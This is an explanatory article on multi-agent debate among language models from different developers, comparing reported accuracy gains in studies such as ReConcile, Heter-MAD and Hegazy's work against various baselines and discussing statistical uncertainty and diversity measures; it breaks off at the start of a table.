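# Measured accuracy and diversity gains from debates among language models of different developers

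## How debates among models work and how a gain is measured

A debate among language models turns several attempts at a question into one answer. Several instances of a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT) answer the same question. Each instance then reads the others' answers and reasons, and may revise its own. Researchers have tried debate mostly on questions with a known right answer, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice exams, where they can count how often it helps.

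In most early experiments, all the participants were copies of one model. Other researchers have used models from different developers, hoping that models with different training make different mistakes and can correct one another. The measured gain depends partly on which score researchers compare the debate's result with, and a different comparison can turn a gain into a loss.

### One debate, step by step

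In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure that much later work builds on. One of their examples is a word problem about finding the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

Two copies of the model first answer independently. The first sets up the algebra wrongly and, after some trial and error, answers 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and uses these to calculate a total of 595 gems. The experimenters then paste each answer, with its reasoning, into a new prompt for the other copy and ask for an updated response. The first copy now adopts the figure of 140 rubies but makes a new mistake about the emeralds and answers 560. The second stays at 595. After one more exchange, both copies answer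 595.

Nearly all the panels that Du and colleagues ran settled on a single answer in this way, though sometimes on a wrong one. Prompts that encouraged each copy to hold on to its own solution made the debates longer and the final answers better. In some cases, every copy started with a wrong answer but the panel still ended with the right one. A vote over the first answers could not have produced these results, because a vote can only pick an answer that some participant has already given.

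If the participants still disagree after the last round, some rule has to turn their answers into one. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the common pattern, in which participants answer independently, debate, and then reach a consensus through either a majority vote or a judge, a further model instance that picks the final answer. In a related method, mixture-of-agents, one model merges the answers of several into a new one. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes collaborative debates, in which participants pool their reasoning, from adversarial ones, in which one participant is instructed to oppose another. An older proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, also called debate, has AI systems argue in front of a human judge to check whether powerful systems are accurate and safe.

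Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds of debate. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one copy got 77% right, a majority vote among several copies got 81%, and debate got 85%. So half of the eight-point improvement came from taking a majority vote, which doesn't require the copies to read each other's answers.

### Same-model and mixed panels

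Copies of one model can disagree because models generate text with some randomness, but the copies share their training data and design. If training left a gap or a false fact in the model, every copy has it, and the debate contains nothing that could correct it. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) make this argument against same-model debate in *RECONCILE*. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect models with different data and training methods to compensate for one another's weaknesses.

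In the first test, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT, from OpenAI, debate Bard, from Google, on only 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two in debate solved 17, a gain of three over the better model. But there is no score for two copies of ChatGPT debating the same problems, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Bard and how much from debate itself.

Papers usually call same-model panels "homogeneous" and mixed ones "heterogeneous", but a "heterogeneous" panel doesn't always include models from different developers. The formal definition of a heterogeneous debate in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) includes debates where a single model is given sufficiently different instructions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports on "heterogeneous" panels that contain only variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B,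 both from Alibaba. The best of these panels had five models, all trained from the same Qwen3-4B base and different only in the last stage of training. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) comes closer to mixing developers, but its rule only excludes teams with two models of the same developer and generation, so a team could still include both a Qwen3 and a Qwen3.5 model. Models from different developers may also not be independent. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for instance, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further.

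### Choosing the score to beat

Suppose one model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly on its own and another answers 70%. After they debate, the panel answers 78% correctly. A paper can accurately report this as a gain of 3 points over the models' average of 75%, or as a loss of 2 points compared with the better model alone.

These two comparisons use the average-member baseline and the best-member baseline. Three others are common. One replaces the mixed panel with copies of a single model that debate under the same rules. Another keeps the mixed panel and removes the debate, so that the models answer separately and a majority vote decides. The last is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced. It samples one model several times on the same question and keeps the most frequent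 answer:

ŷ = the answer y that maximises Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = y)

Here yᵢ is the answer in sample i, and 1(yᵢ = y) equals 1 if that answer is y and 0 otherwise. The votes all come from samples of one model, with no exchange of reasons between them. With 40 samples per question, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Any debate that makes many calls to a model therefore has to be compared with this kind of voting.

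D is the accuracy of the mixed debate, aᵢ is the accuracy of model i alone, and Hᵢ is the accuracy of a debate among copies of model i. V is the accuracy of a majority vote of the mixed panel, and Sᵢ is the accuracy of self-consistency with model i at the same budget as the debate. For the toy case, we assume accuracies of 82% and 73% for the same-model debates, 79% for the vote (over several samples from each model, to avoid ties), and 83% for self-consistency with the stronger model.

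| Baseline | Gain of the mixed debate | Toy case, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | D − (a₁ + … + aₘ)/m | 78 − 75 = +3 |
| Best member | D − max aᵢ | 78 − 80 = −2 |
| Same-model debate, average | D − (H₁ + … + Hₘ)/m | 78 − 77.5 = +0.5 |
| Same-model debate, best | D − max Hᵢ | 78 − 82 = −4 |
| Majority vote of the same panel | D − V | 78 − 79 = −1 |
| Self-consistency at equal budget | D − max Sᵢ | 78 − 83 = −5 |

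The average member is the easiest of these to beat, and a weaker panel can make the gain over it look larger. If a model that scores 50% replaces the 70% model and the debate's accuracy falls from 78% to 74%, the average member's score drops to 65%. The reported gain then rises from 3 points to 9, even though the panel is worse. The best member is a fairer standard for anyone who could use that model instead, though they would have to know in advance which model is best.

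The measured gain from a mixed panel depends on which same-model result it is compared with. Li and colleagues had three small models from different developers debate three sets of text questions, and the mixed panel averaged 72.9%. They compared this with the worst same-model result, 63.6%, and the best, also 72.9%, so the gain is either 9.3 points or zero. But the best figure is the mean of the top same-model scores on each question set, and a different model had the top score each time. Matching that figure with one model per set would require choosing the models after seeing the results. No single model's debates averaged more than about 72.2% across the three sets, so the mixed panel beat each of them by at least about 0.7 points.

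Comparing a mixed debate with a same-model debate in the same format isolates the effect of mixing models, while comparing it with a majority vote of the same mixed panel isolates the effect of the exchange. A mixed debate could beat every same-model debate even if discussion added nothing, in which case a vote among the same models would do just as well. Ferreira and colleagues matched this voting control closely to the debate. For each team of three models that debated for three rounds, they drew nine separate answers from the same three models in the same proportions and took the majority.

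Debate and independent sampling can be compared at equal numbers of answers. Three participants over three rounds generate nine answers, so the natural match is nine independent samples. Yang and colleagues also match by number of answers, comparing 16 samples from one model with two debaters over eight rounds, four over four, or eight over two. But debate takes more computation for the same number of answers, because debaters must reread everyone's earlier answers in each round. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, debate generated about as much text as nine separate samples but processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill usage) and took 1.6 times as long. A comparison at equal numbers of answers therefore favors debate by allowing it more computation.

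### Points, percentages and chance

A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 5 percentage points and a relative gain of 10%, and both are written with a percent sign in papers. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure for the simplest kind of mixed debate is a relative gain of 6.4%. The mixed debate between GPT-4o-mini (from OpenAI) and Llama 3.1 70B (from Meta) scored 76.7%, which is 4.6 points above the 72.1% average of the two models' same-model debates. It is 2.4 points above the better of those two debates, which scored 74.3%. Wang and colleagues report their GSM8K gain as +17.9%, meaning percentage points; the relative gain would be about 32%.

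Gains of this size raise the question of chance, which enters in two ways. A model that gets the same question twice may answer it differently. And the questions themselves are a sample, so another hundred of the same kind might have suited one method better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = prediction variance + data variance

Prediction variance is the spread of a model's results on a fixed question, averaged over the questions. Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Repeating an experiment on the same questions measures only prediction variance. Chen and colleagues calculate their "±" from at least three runs on the same 100 questions, so it can be small even when a new set of questions would change the ranking.

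*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the textbook formula for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If a method answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The margins that Du and colleagues report for their GSM8K scores match this formula to within a tenth of a point. Their scores of 85% for debate and 81% for a vote therefore each lie well within the other's 95% interval. The gap was much wider on their arithmetic problems, at 81.8% against 69.0%, and chance is a poor explanation for it.

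A simple remedy is to compare the two methods question by question. Both will get most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong, and those questions add nothing to the difference between their scores. Miller computes the standard error of that difference as √(Var(dᵢ)/n), where dᵢ is the difference between the two scores on question i and n is the number of questions. Suppose that in the toy case, on 100 questions, the stronger model alone is right and the debate wrong on six, and the reverse happens on four. The debate is then 2 points behind. The standard error of that difference is 5.8 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated and 3.2 if they are paired. Even with pairing, the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +4 points, and it would take about 960 questions with the same rate of disagreement for the interval around a 2-point gap to exclude zero.

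Averaging several answers to each question also helps, because it reduces the prediction variance. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Many of the debate experiments use 100 questions per task, so a gain of 2 or 3 points on one task is weak evidence without paired intervals.

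### Measuring how much answers differ

A mixed panel might also widen the range of answers, whether or not its final answer is right more often. Answer diversity is how much the answers to one question differ, in wording or in position. Researchers can count distinct final answers for arithmetic, but they need a measure of similarity for free text.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed theirs to compare machine-written sentences, such as translations, with human ones. A language model, originally Google's BERT, turns every token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. Each token is then matched to the most similar token in the other text, by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Averaging the best matches over the tokens of the reference text gives recall R, averaging them over the tokens of the other text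 gives precision P, and the usual score combines the two:

F = 2PR/(P + R)

Averaging the score over every pair of answers from a panel gives a measure of diversity, with lower values for more varied answers. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow band, which makes small differences hard to read. The score's inventors therefore rescale it to (F − b)/(1 − b), where F is the raw score and the floor b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b is 0.85, for example, raw scores of 0.88 and 0.91 become 0.2 and 0.4. Even after rescaling, two answers that share nearly all their words but reach opposite verdicts can still score as similar.

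The Vendi Score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, looks at the whole set at once and estimates the effective number of distinct answers in it. One first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical answers and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones, and enters the similarity of each pair among the n answers in a table K with n rows and n columns. The score is

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

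where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. They are never negative and always sum to one, so they behave like the shares of different species in a population, and ecologists use the same formula to count species. If all n answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all are wholly dissimilar, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Three answers of which two are identical and the third shares nothing with them give eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a score of about 1.9. That is slightly less than two, because the two kinds of answer are not equally common.

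The Vendi Score depends on how the similarity function compares answers. Suppose three models all answer yes to a question, for three unrelated reasons. The score is 1 if the function compares only verdicts, but could be nearly 3 if it compares the reasons. A high score does not mean the answers are good, since a panel that answered at random would also score very high. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a separate measure of quality.

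## Experiments that replace identical debaters with models from different developers

Du and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT with Bard covered only 20 problems and had no same-model debate for comparison. Three later studies compared mixed debates with same-model debates on more benchmarks, and all three reported that mixing models helps. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, and in one study a single model working alone did slightly better than the mixed debate.

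### ReConcile's round table

Chen and colleagues first released their method, ReConcile, in 2023 and published it in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The main panel consists of ChatGPT, Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. (The "Bard" in these experiments was chat-bison-001, a model that Google offered to programmers.)

Each model answers the question, explains its reasoning step by step and states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. If the answers differ, each model gets a new prompt with all the answers, explanations and confidences from the previous round. The prompt groups the explanations by answer, so a model might see two arguments for "yes" together and then one for "no". The models then answer again. The discussion stops when all three agree, or after three rounds at most, and a weighted vote gives the team's answer:

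â = the answer a that maximises Σᵢ f(pᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the latest answer of model i, pᵢ is its stated confidence, and f converts that confidence into a voting weight. Language models' stated confidence tends to be high whether or not they are right, so f stretches the differences near the top of the scale. A confidence of exactly 1 gets a weight of 1. From 0.9 up to 1 the weight is 0.8, from 0.8 up to 0.9 it is 0.5, between 0.6 and 0.8 it is 0.3, and anything lower gets 0.1. One model with a confidence of 0.95 therefore outvotes two models that agree on a different answer with a confidence of 0.75 each, by 0.8 to 0.6.

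The prompts also include what Chen and colleagues call convincing samples, which are questions that a model got wrong at first but got right after reading a human-written explanation. One of them asks whether slime lilies belong to a different scientific family than asparagus. Bard wrongly answered yes, but answered no when its prompt included the human explanation that slime lilies are albuca plants, which belong to the asparagus family. There are four such samples for each model, and the other models see them during the discussion as examples of explanations that change that model's answer.

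### What the main results compare

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether an astrologer would focus on the densest terrestrial planet for a Friday horoscope. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematical word problems, and Date Understanding asks for dates that follow from a short text. All scores below are percentages. The first row is the mean of the three models' separate scores, and the other rows are scores from Chen and colleagues.

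| Method | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 70.1 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 46.2 | 65.5 |
| Best member (Claude 2) | 73.7 | 66.7 | 79.3 | 60.3 | 78.7 |
| Self-consistency with ChatGPT | 73.3 | 70.9 | 80.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| Best same-model debate | 71.3 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| ReConcile | 79.0 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 66.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75.6 | 73.3 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 89.0 |

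Averaged over the five benchmarks, ReConcile scores 15.2 points higher than its average member, 6.6 higher than Claude 2 alone and 5.7 higher than the best same-model debate. Its gain over the best same-model debate is 11.4 points on Date Understanding, which the abstract reports as "up to 11.4%", and 0.7 points on AQuA.

The same-model debates were a fairly weak baseline. Debates among copies of Claude 2 averaged 69.7% over the five benchmarks, while a single Claude 2 averaged 71.7%. On GSM8K, debate lowered Claude 2's accuracy by almost 9 points. Chen and colleagues applied self-consistency, a vote over repeated answers from one model, only to ChatGPT, even though Claude 2 was the better model on all five benchmarks. On the date questions, self-consistency with ChatGPT scored almost 10 points below a single answer from Claude 2. It remains unknown how ReConcile would compare with self-consistency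 using Claude 2.

The same-model debates also followed Du and colleagues' procedure, so they lacked ReConcile's grouped answers, stated confidences and convincing samples. ReConcile's lead over them therefore combines the effects of mixing models and using a different debate format.

### Changing only the models

On StrategyQA, Chen and colleagues removed one part of ReConcile at a time.

| Version of ReConcile | StrategyQA score (%) | Change (points) |
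|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.0 | |
| Three copies of ChatGPT instead of three models | 72.2 | −6.8 |
| No convincing samples | 74.5 | −4.5 |
| No grouping of answers | 76.7 | −2.3 |
| No confidences, simple majority vote | 77.7 | −1.3 |

Replacing the mixed panel with three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy more than any other change Chen and colleagues tested, and they conclude that the variety of models is critical. But ChatGPT was the weakest of the three models on StrategyQA, at 67.3% alone, so the replacement made the panel less able as well as less varied. Three copies of ChatGPT gained 4.9 points over a single ChatGPT, while the mixed panel gained 5.3 points over Claude 2, its best member. By this measure, mixing models added less than half a point to the gain that copies got from the same format. The mixed panel gained 8.9 points over its average member, and by that measure mixing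 added 4 points. Chen and colleagues did not test three copies of Claude 2 in the ReConcile format, which would have shown which figure is closer to the truth.

The comparison with single models is also uneven, because the convincing samples give the panel solved questions from the same benchmark, with correct answers and human reasoning, while the single models in the main table had no examples. Without the samples, the mixed panel scored 74.5%, only 0.8 points above Claude 2 alone. Human explanations chosen without checking that they corrected a model's mistake raised the panel's score only to 75.0%, so adding more human text is not enough to produce the effect. The selected samples also helped an ordinary debate among copies of ChatGPT, but the gain was smaller, from 66.7% to 69.5%.

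The best answer to this objection is the result on Date Understanding, which the extra information can't explain. The benchmark has no human explanations, so the panel had no convincing samples there, and it still beat Claude 2 alone by 8 points and the best same-model debate by 11.4.

Chen and colleagues also tried a panel that included GPT-4, which scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, 12.1 points above GPT-4 alone. The best same-model debate reached 83.7%, so the gain from mixing models and ReConcile's other additions was 4 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they combined GPT-4 and Claude 2 with DeepSeekMath, a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for mathematics. DeepSeekMath alone scored 50.5%, and the panel scored 58.3%. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the panel scored 57.7% and its best member 51.3%. Including MATH and ANLI, ReConcile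 beat the best member by 5.3 to 8 points on all seven benchmarks, which is better evidence than any single score.

### The vote and the discussion

Chen and colleagues also report StrategyQA scores after every round, which makes it possible to separate the vote from the discussion.

| Stage | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Team vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
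| After one round | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| After two rounds | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| After three rounds | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

The vote over the first answers was only 0.6 points better than Claude 2's own answers. Two rounds of discussion then added 4.7 points, and the third round added nothing. In Du and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, half of the improvement came from the vote. The first vote probably helped so little with these three models because they often failed on the same questions. If models with these accuracies erred independently, a simple majority of the three would be right about 81% of the time.

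All three models improved individually over the three rounds. ChatGPT gained 6 points, Bard gained 5, and Claude 2 gained a little over 3.

The exchange of reasons may not account for the whole 4.7-point gain, because after two rounds the panel had produced up to nine answers to a question, compared with three for the first vote. Chen and colleagues did not run the matching control, a vote over nine separate answers from the same models. When Ferreira and colleagues later ran such controls on small open models, debate showed no gain over the controls.

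The convincing samples may have contributed too, depending on when the models first received them. In the main description of ReConcile, the models give their first answers without examples, but in the appendix the first prompt also includes the samples. The scores fit the appendix better, since ChatGPT's first answers scored 71.0% here and 67.3% in the main table, and Bard's scored 71.7% and 69.3%. If the first prompt did include the samples, the later rise cannot be explained by their being introduced during the discussion, though they could still have made the discussion more productive.

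Chen and colleagues also write that the panel reached consensus on every question by the third round, which doesn't match the scores in the table. If it had done so in those runs, all three models would have given the same final answers and scored the same as the team, but the models scored about 77% and the team 78.7%.

### How far 100 questions can go

With 100 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. ReConcile leads the best same-model debate on StrategyQA by 7.7 points, but the 95% margin on that difference is about ±12 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The 6.8-point difference from swapping the models has a similar margin. Of the five gaps between ReConcile and the best same-model debate, only the one on Date Understanding is larger than its margin, and only slightly.

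The five benchmarks together are more convincing. The average gap is 5.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the methods question by question would probably narrow that margin. The calculation also slightly disadvantages ReConcile, because it uses the best same-model debate on each benchmark, which can only be picked after seeing the results.

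The choice of voting weights may have inflated ReConcile's scores. Chen and colleagues compared five sets of weights on StrategyQA and GSM8K and kept the best one. That set's scores, 79% on StrategyQA and 85% on GSM8K, match the main results, so they seem to have chosen the weights using the test questions. The other sets scored up to 3 points lower. With a simple majority vote, ReConcile scored 83% on GSM8K, the same as a debate among three copies of ChatGPT.

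So ReConcile probably did beat each of its members, and the date questions suggest that it could do so without human help. The experiments show much less clearly how much of the gain came from using models from different developers. In support of their explanation, Chen and colleagues also report that the mixed panel's first responses were less alike than those of three ChatGPTs.

### Drawing each turn at random

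Zhang and colleagues changed the debate as little as possible. Their method, Heter-MAD, randomly picks GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B to write the response whenever a participant must answer. They tested it in four debate frameworks, the simplest of which is Du and colleagues' procedure, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

This design removes several doubts about ReConcile. The mixed debates need no human explanations or special voting weights, and Zhang and colleagues also ran same-model debates with each model, so the comparison changes only the models.

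The random draw can help mainly on questions that only one of the two models can solve, because the right answer can then reach a participant that would have missed it. If both models can solve a question, copies of either would have done just as well. If neither can, there is usually no right answer to spread through the debate.

Even on a question that one model always gets right and the other always gets wrong, mixing the models would gain nothing on average if they voted without discussion. If each of three participants is equally likely to be either model, at least one is the capable model in seven cases out of eight, but the capable model has a majority in only half. Groups of identical models would also average half, because copies of the capable model would always be right and copies of the other would always be wrong. Discussion improves on that average only if it moves participants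 toward the right answer more often than away from it.

In this simplified picture, let s be the share of questions that exactly one of the models can solve, and r the share of those that the mixed debate gets right. Then

gain over the average same-model debate = (r − ½) · s

In Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixed debate scored 4.6 points above the average of the two same-model debates, which scored 74.3% and 69.9%. Suppose that exactly one of the two models can solve 20% of the questions. The stronger model would then solve 12.2 of those 20 points and the weaker one 7.8, an average of 10. To gain 4.6 points, the mixed debate would have to solve 14.6, or 73% of these split questions, so it would usually settle on the right answer when only one model could find it. Even if it solved every split question, those questions would have to make up at least 9.2% of the total to produce a 4.6-point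 gain.

The 20% is only an illustration, and real models solve the same question on some attempts and fail on others. But the formula shows why the average same-model debate is an easy baseline to beat. A mixed panel can beat it whenever right answers win models over a little more often than wrong ones do, even if a debate among copies of the better model would have been more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' headline gain of 6.4% is relative to that average, and the gain over the better same-model debate is 3.2%. A single GPT-4o-mini prompted to reason step by step before answering does better than any of these debates. It averages about 77.0% over the nine benchmarks, 0.3 points more than the mixed debate.

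| Baseline for the mixed debate (76.7%) | Baseline score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two same-model debates | 72.1 | +4.6 |
| Better same-model debate | 74.3 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, reasoning step by step | 77.0 | −0.3 |

The better same-model debate scored 2.7 points below GPT-4o-mini alone, and mixing models made up most of that difference. This is still evidence that adding a second developer's model improves a debate. But the result gives someone with access to GPT-4o-mini no reason to set up a debate, because the debate needs many more model calls for about the same accuracy.

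Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their wider comparison, which covered four models on the nine benchmarks. Same-model debates under Du and colleagues' procedure beat step-by-step prompting in only 5 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in 16 and lost in 15.

### The largest reported gain

*Diversity of Thought Elicits Stronger Reasoning Capabilities in Multi-Agent Debate Frameworks* (Hegazy, 2024) reports a much larger effect. Three models answer a math problem, and another model, always Google's Gemini-Pro, summarizes their responses. The debaters read the summary and answer again. After four rounds, the last summary gives the panel's answer.

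The main panel consisted of Gemini-Pro, PaLM 2-M and Mixtral. On GSM8K, they scored 78%, 64% and 70% individually. After four rounds of debate, the panel scored 91%, which is 20.3 points above their average score and 13 above the best. Three copies of Gemini-Pro reached 82% with the same procedure, so mixing models added 9 points.

This control is better than the one in ReConcile's ablation because it uses copies of the panel's strongest member. The same model also wrote the summaries in both conditions, so a better summarizer can't explain the difference. But only Mixtral, from Mistral AI, came from outside Google, so much of any gain from the mix could have come from combining two generations of Google models. Hegazy did not test Gemini-Pro with only one of the two partners, which would have separated these effects.

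Hegazy also gives no error margins and does not state how many problems the panels were given. A gap of 9 points would be far too large for chance on GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 problems, but on 100 problems, the usual number in this research, the margin of error would be slightly over 9 points. Hegazy does not compare the debates with a vote over separate answers from the same three models, so the share of the gain that came from discussion is unknown.

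The panel's 91% is better described as a tie with GPT-4 than as the win Hegazy stresses, because Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 90.7% on their sample of GSM8K.

The experiments on other benchmarks have weaker controls. On ASDiv, a set of elementary-school word problems, a panel of Gemini Flash 1.5, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 scored 94%, which is 8.7 points above the members' average but 5 above Gemini Flash 1.5, which scored 89% alone. The same three models also debated problems from MATH, where Gemini Flash 1.5 scored 55% alone and the other two 32% and 33%. For MATH, Hegazy compares the panel with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were not in it. Hegazy reports no debate among copies of Gemini Flash 1.5 on either benchmark, so these results can't show what mixing different models added.

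Two panels of small models came closer to a real mix of developers. One combined Gemma 7B from Google, Mistral 7B from Mistral AI and Llama 2 7B from Meta, and improved by 17% on GSM8K by the fourth round. The other, with even smaller models, improved by 10%. Hegazy takes this as a sign that diversity helps at every scale. However, Gemini-Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the summaries for these panels too. Its summaries could easily have corrected the small models' mistakes, so the debaters may have learned from Gemini-Pro rather than from one another. The diversity experiment on small models lacks the natural control, which would be a panel of copies of one small model with the same summarizer.

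### Stronger and weaker partners

Hegazy also found that debate made one mixed panel worse. Mixtral debated with two weaker models, Gemma 7B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B, which both started below 30% on GSM8K. The summary of the models' first answers was right 69% of the time, and this fell to 66% as they debated. Gemma improved, solving more than half of the problems by the third round, but Mixtral lost more than 20% as soon as the debate began and recovered only partly. When Gemma 7B was the strong model, with two still smaller partners, it lost accuracy in the same way.

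Hegazy concludes that debaters should differ in design but be of similar size. GPT-4 improved in a panel with models that Chen and colleagues describe as weaker, which seems to contradict this, but it was hardly ahead on the questions they used, scoring 75.6% on StrategyQA against 73.7% for Claude 2. Mixtral, by contrast, was more than 40 points ahead of its partners. Accuracy on the questions being debated may therefore be a better guide to matching debaters than model size or general reputation.

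## Later tests with stronger controls

Neither the ReConcile experiments nor Hegazy's compared debate with a vote over an equal number of separate answers from the same models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 add this control and others that are harder to beat than the average model in the group. They suggest that combining models can raise accuracy, but that a vote usually raises it at least as much as a debate does.

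### Mixed debates and the best same-model debate

Li and colleagues tested mixed panels in three debate formats: Du and colleagues' procedure; DMAD, which gives each participant a different way of reasoning, such as writing a small program; and Div-MAD, which tells one participant to oppose another. The text panels drew on Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and InternLM3-8B from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The panels for questions about images drew on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-Next-7B. Each score below is a percentage averaged over three sets of 500 questions. The last column shows the highest average that debates using a single model reached in Li and colleagues' main results.

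| Format and questions | Worst same-model debate | Mixed debate | Best same-model debate | Best single model, from the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' procedure, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| Div-MAD, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| DMAD, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Du and colleagues' procedure, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 61.6 |
| Div-MAD, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
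| DMAD, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 | 61.1 |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the mixed panel trails the best same-model debate in four rows, ties in one and leads in one. The lead is doubtful because the best same-model score reported in that row is 46.0%, but debates among copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.5% in the main results, practically the same as the mixed panel. In two other rows, the reported best is also lower than a score that one model reached in the main results, which shouldn't be possible if both come from the same runs.

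The mixed panels match the best model (last column) in three rows and trail it by 3 to 6 points in the others. Li and colleagues conclude that different models don't necessarily reason differently and that mixing them mostly doesn't help.

That criticism is a little too strong for Du and colleagues' procedure, where the mixed panels did about as well as the best model despite some very weak members. Debates among copies of LLaVA-Next-7B averaged 30% on the image questions, while the mixed panel scored 61.9%. Someone who doesn't know which of three models is best for a task could use a mixed panel to reduce the risk of choosing the wrong one.

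A majority vote over five separate answers from InternLM3-8B averaged 72.7% on the three text sets. The mixed debate scored only 0.2 points higher and needed three models to read and answer one another.

### Two teams with opposite results

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found much larger differences between mixed and same-model teams. Each team has ten participants, who debate for three rounds and then vote. The mixed teams have five copies each of two models, either Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, or Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral-3-8B from Mistral AI. The teams are tested on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. In the control, each participant revises its own answer twice without seeing anyone else's, and the team then votes.

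| Team and task | Mixed debate | Mixed, no exchange | Best same-model debate | Best same-model, no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7 | 35.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Hard | 48.3 | 51.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0 | 50.0 | 39.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 48.0 | 54.5 | 62.0 | 65.3 |

These scores are all for the team's final vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna also report oracle scores, which count a question as solved if any participant has the right answer. The oracle scores are higher, at 42.7% and 67.0% for the two mixed debates on GSM-Hard.

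The paper's summary reports that mixed teams do worse than the best same-model team in six of eight cases. Four of those cases are controls without any exchange. Among the four cases with actual debate, mixed teams do worse in three.

The worst result, 33.7% for Qwen and Llama, is probably weak evidence about the effect of mixing models. Before any exchange, at least one of the ten participants had the right answer on only 19.3% of the problems. A single copy of Qwen solved 25.6% in the main experiment, so five copies should together have solved more than that, even if Llama contributed nothing. A technical fault or a harder set of problems could explain the gap. The exchange can't explain much of the low score, because the same team scored only 35.0% without one.

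Debates between Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 39.3% for debates among copies of Llama and 20.7% for debates among copies of Ministral. The Ministral baseline is unusually weak because its copies gave up a right answer 70% of the time after reading one another's responses. Ten copies of Ministral that revised their answers alone are a fairer baseline, and they scored 48.3%, 13.7 points below the mixed debates.

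This team also scored 12 points higher with the exchange than without it, so the exchange seems to have helped here. With only 100 problems, however, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points if the two scores are treated as independent. On MMLU-Hard, the exchange lowered the team's score by 6.5 points.

### Gains over the weakest member

Some reported gains nearly disappear when measured against a different baseline. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies how to train a model on debate transcripts, but it also includes debates between many pairs of models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. For each pair, it reports the change in accuracy relative to both the weaker and the stronger model.

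| Pair | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Debate | Gain over weaker | Gain over stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
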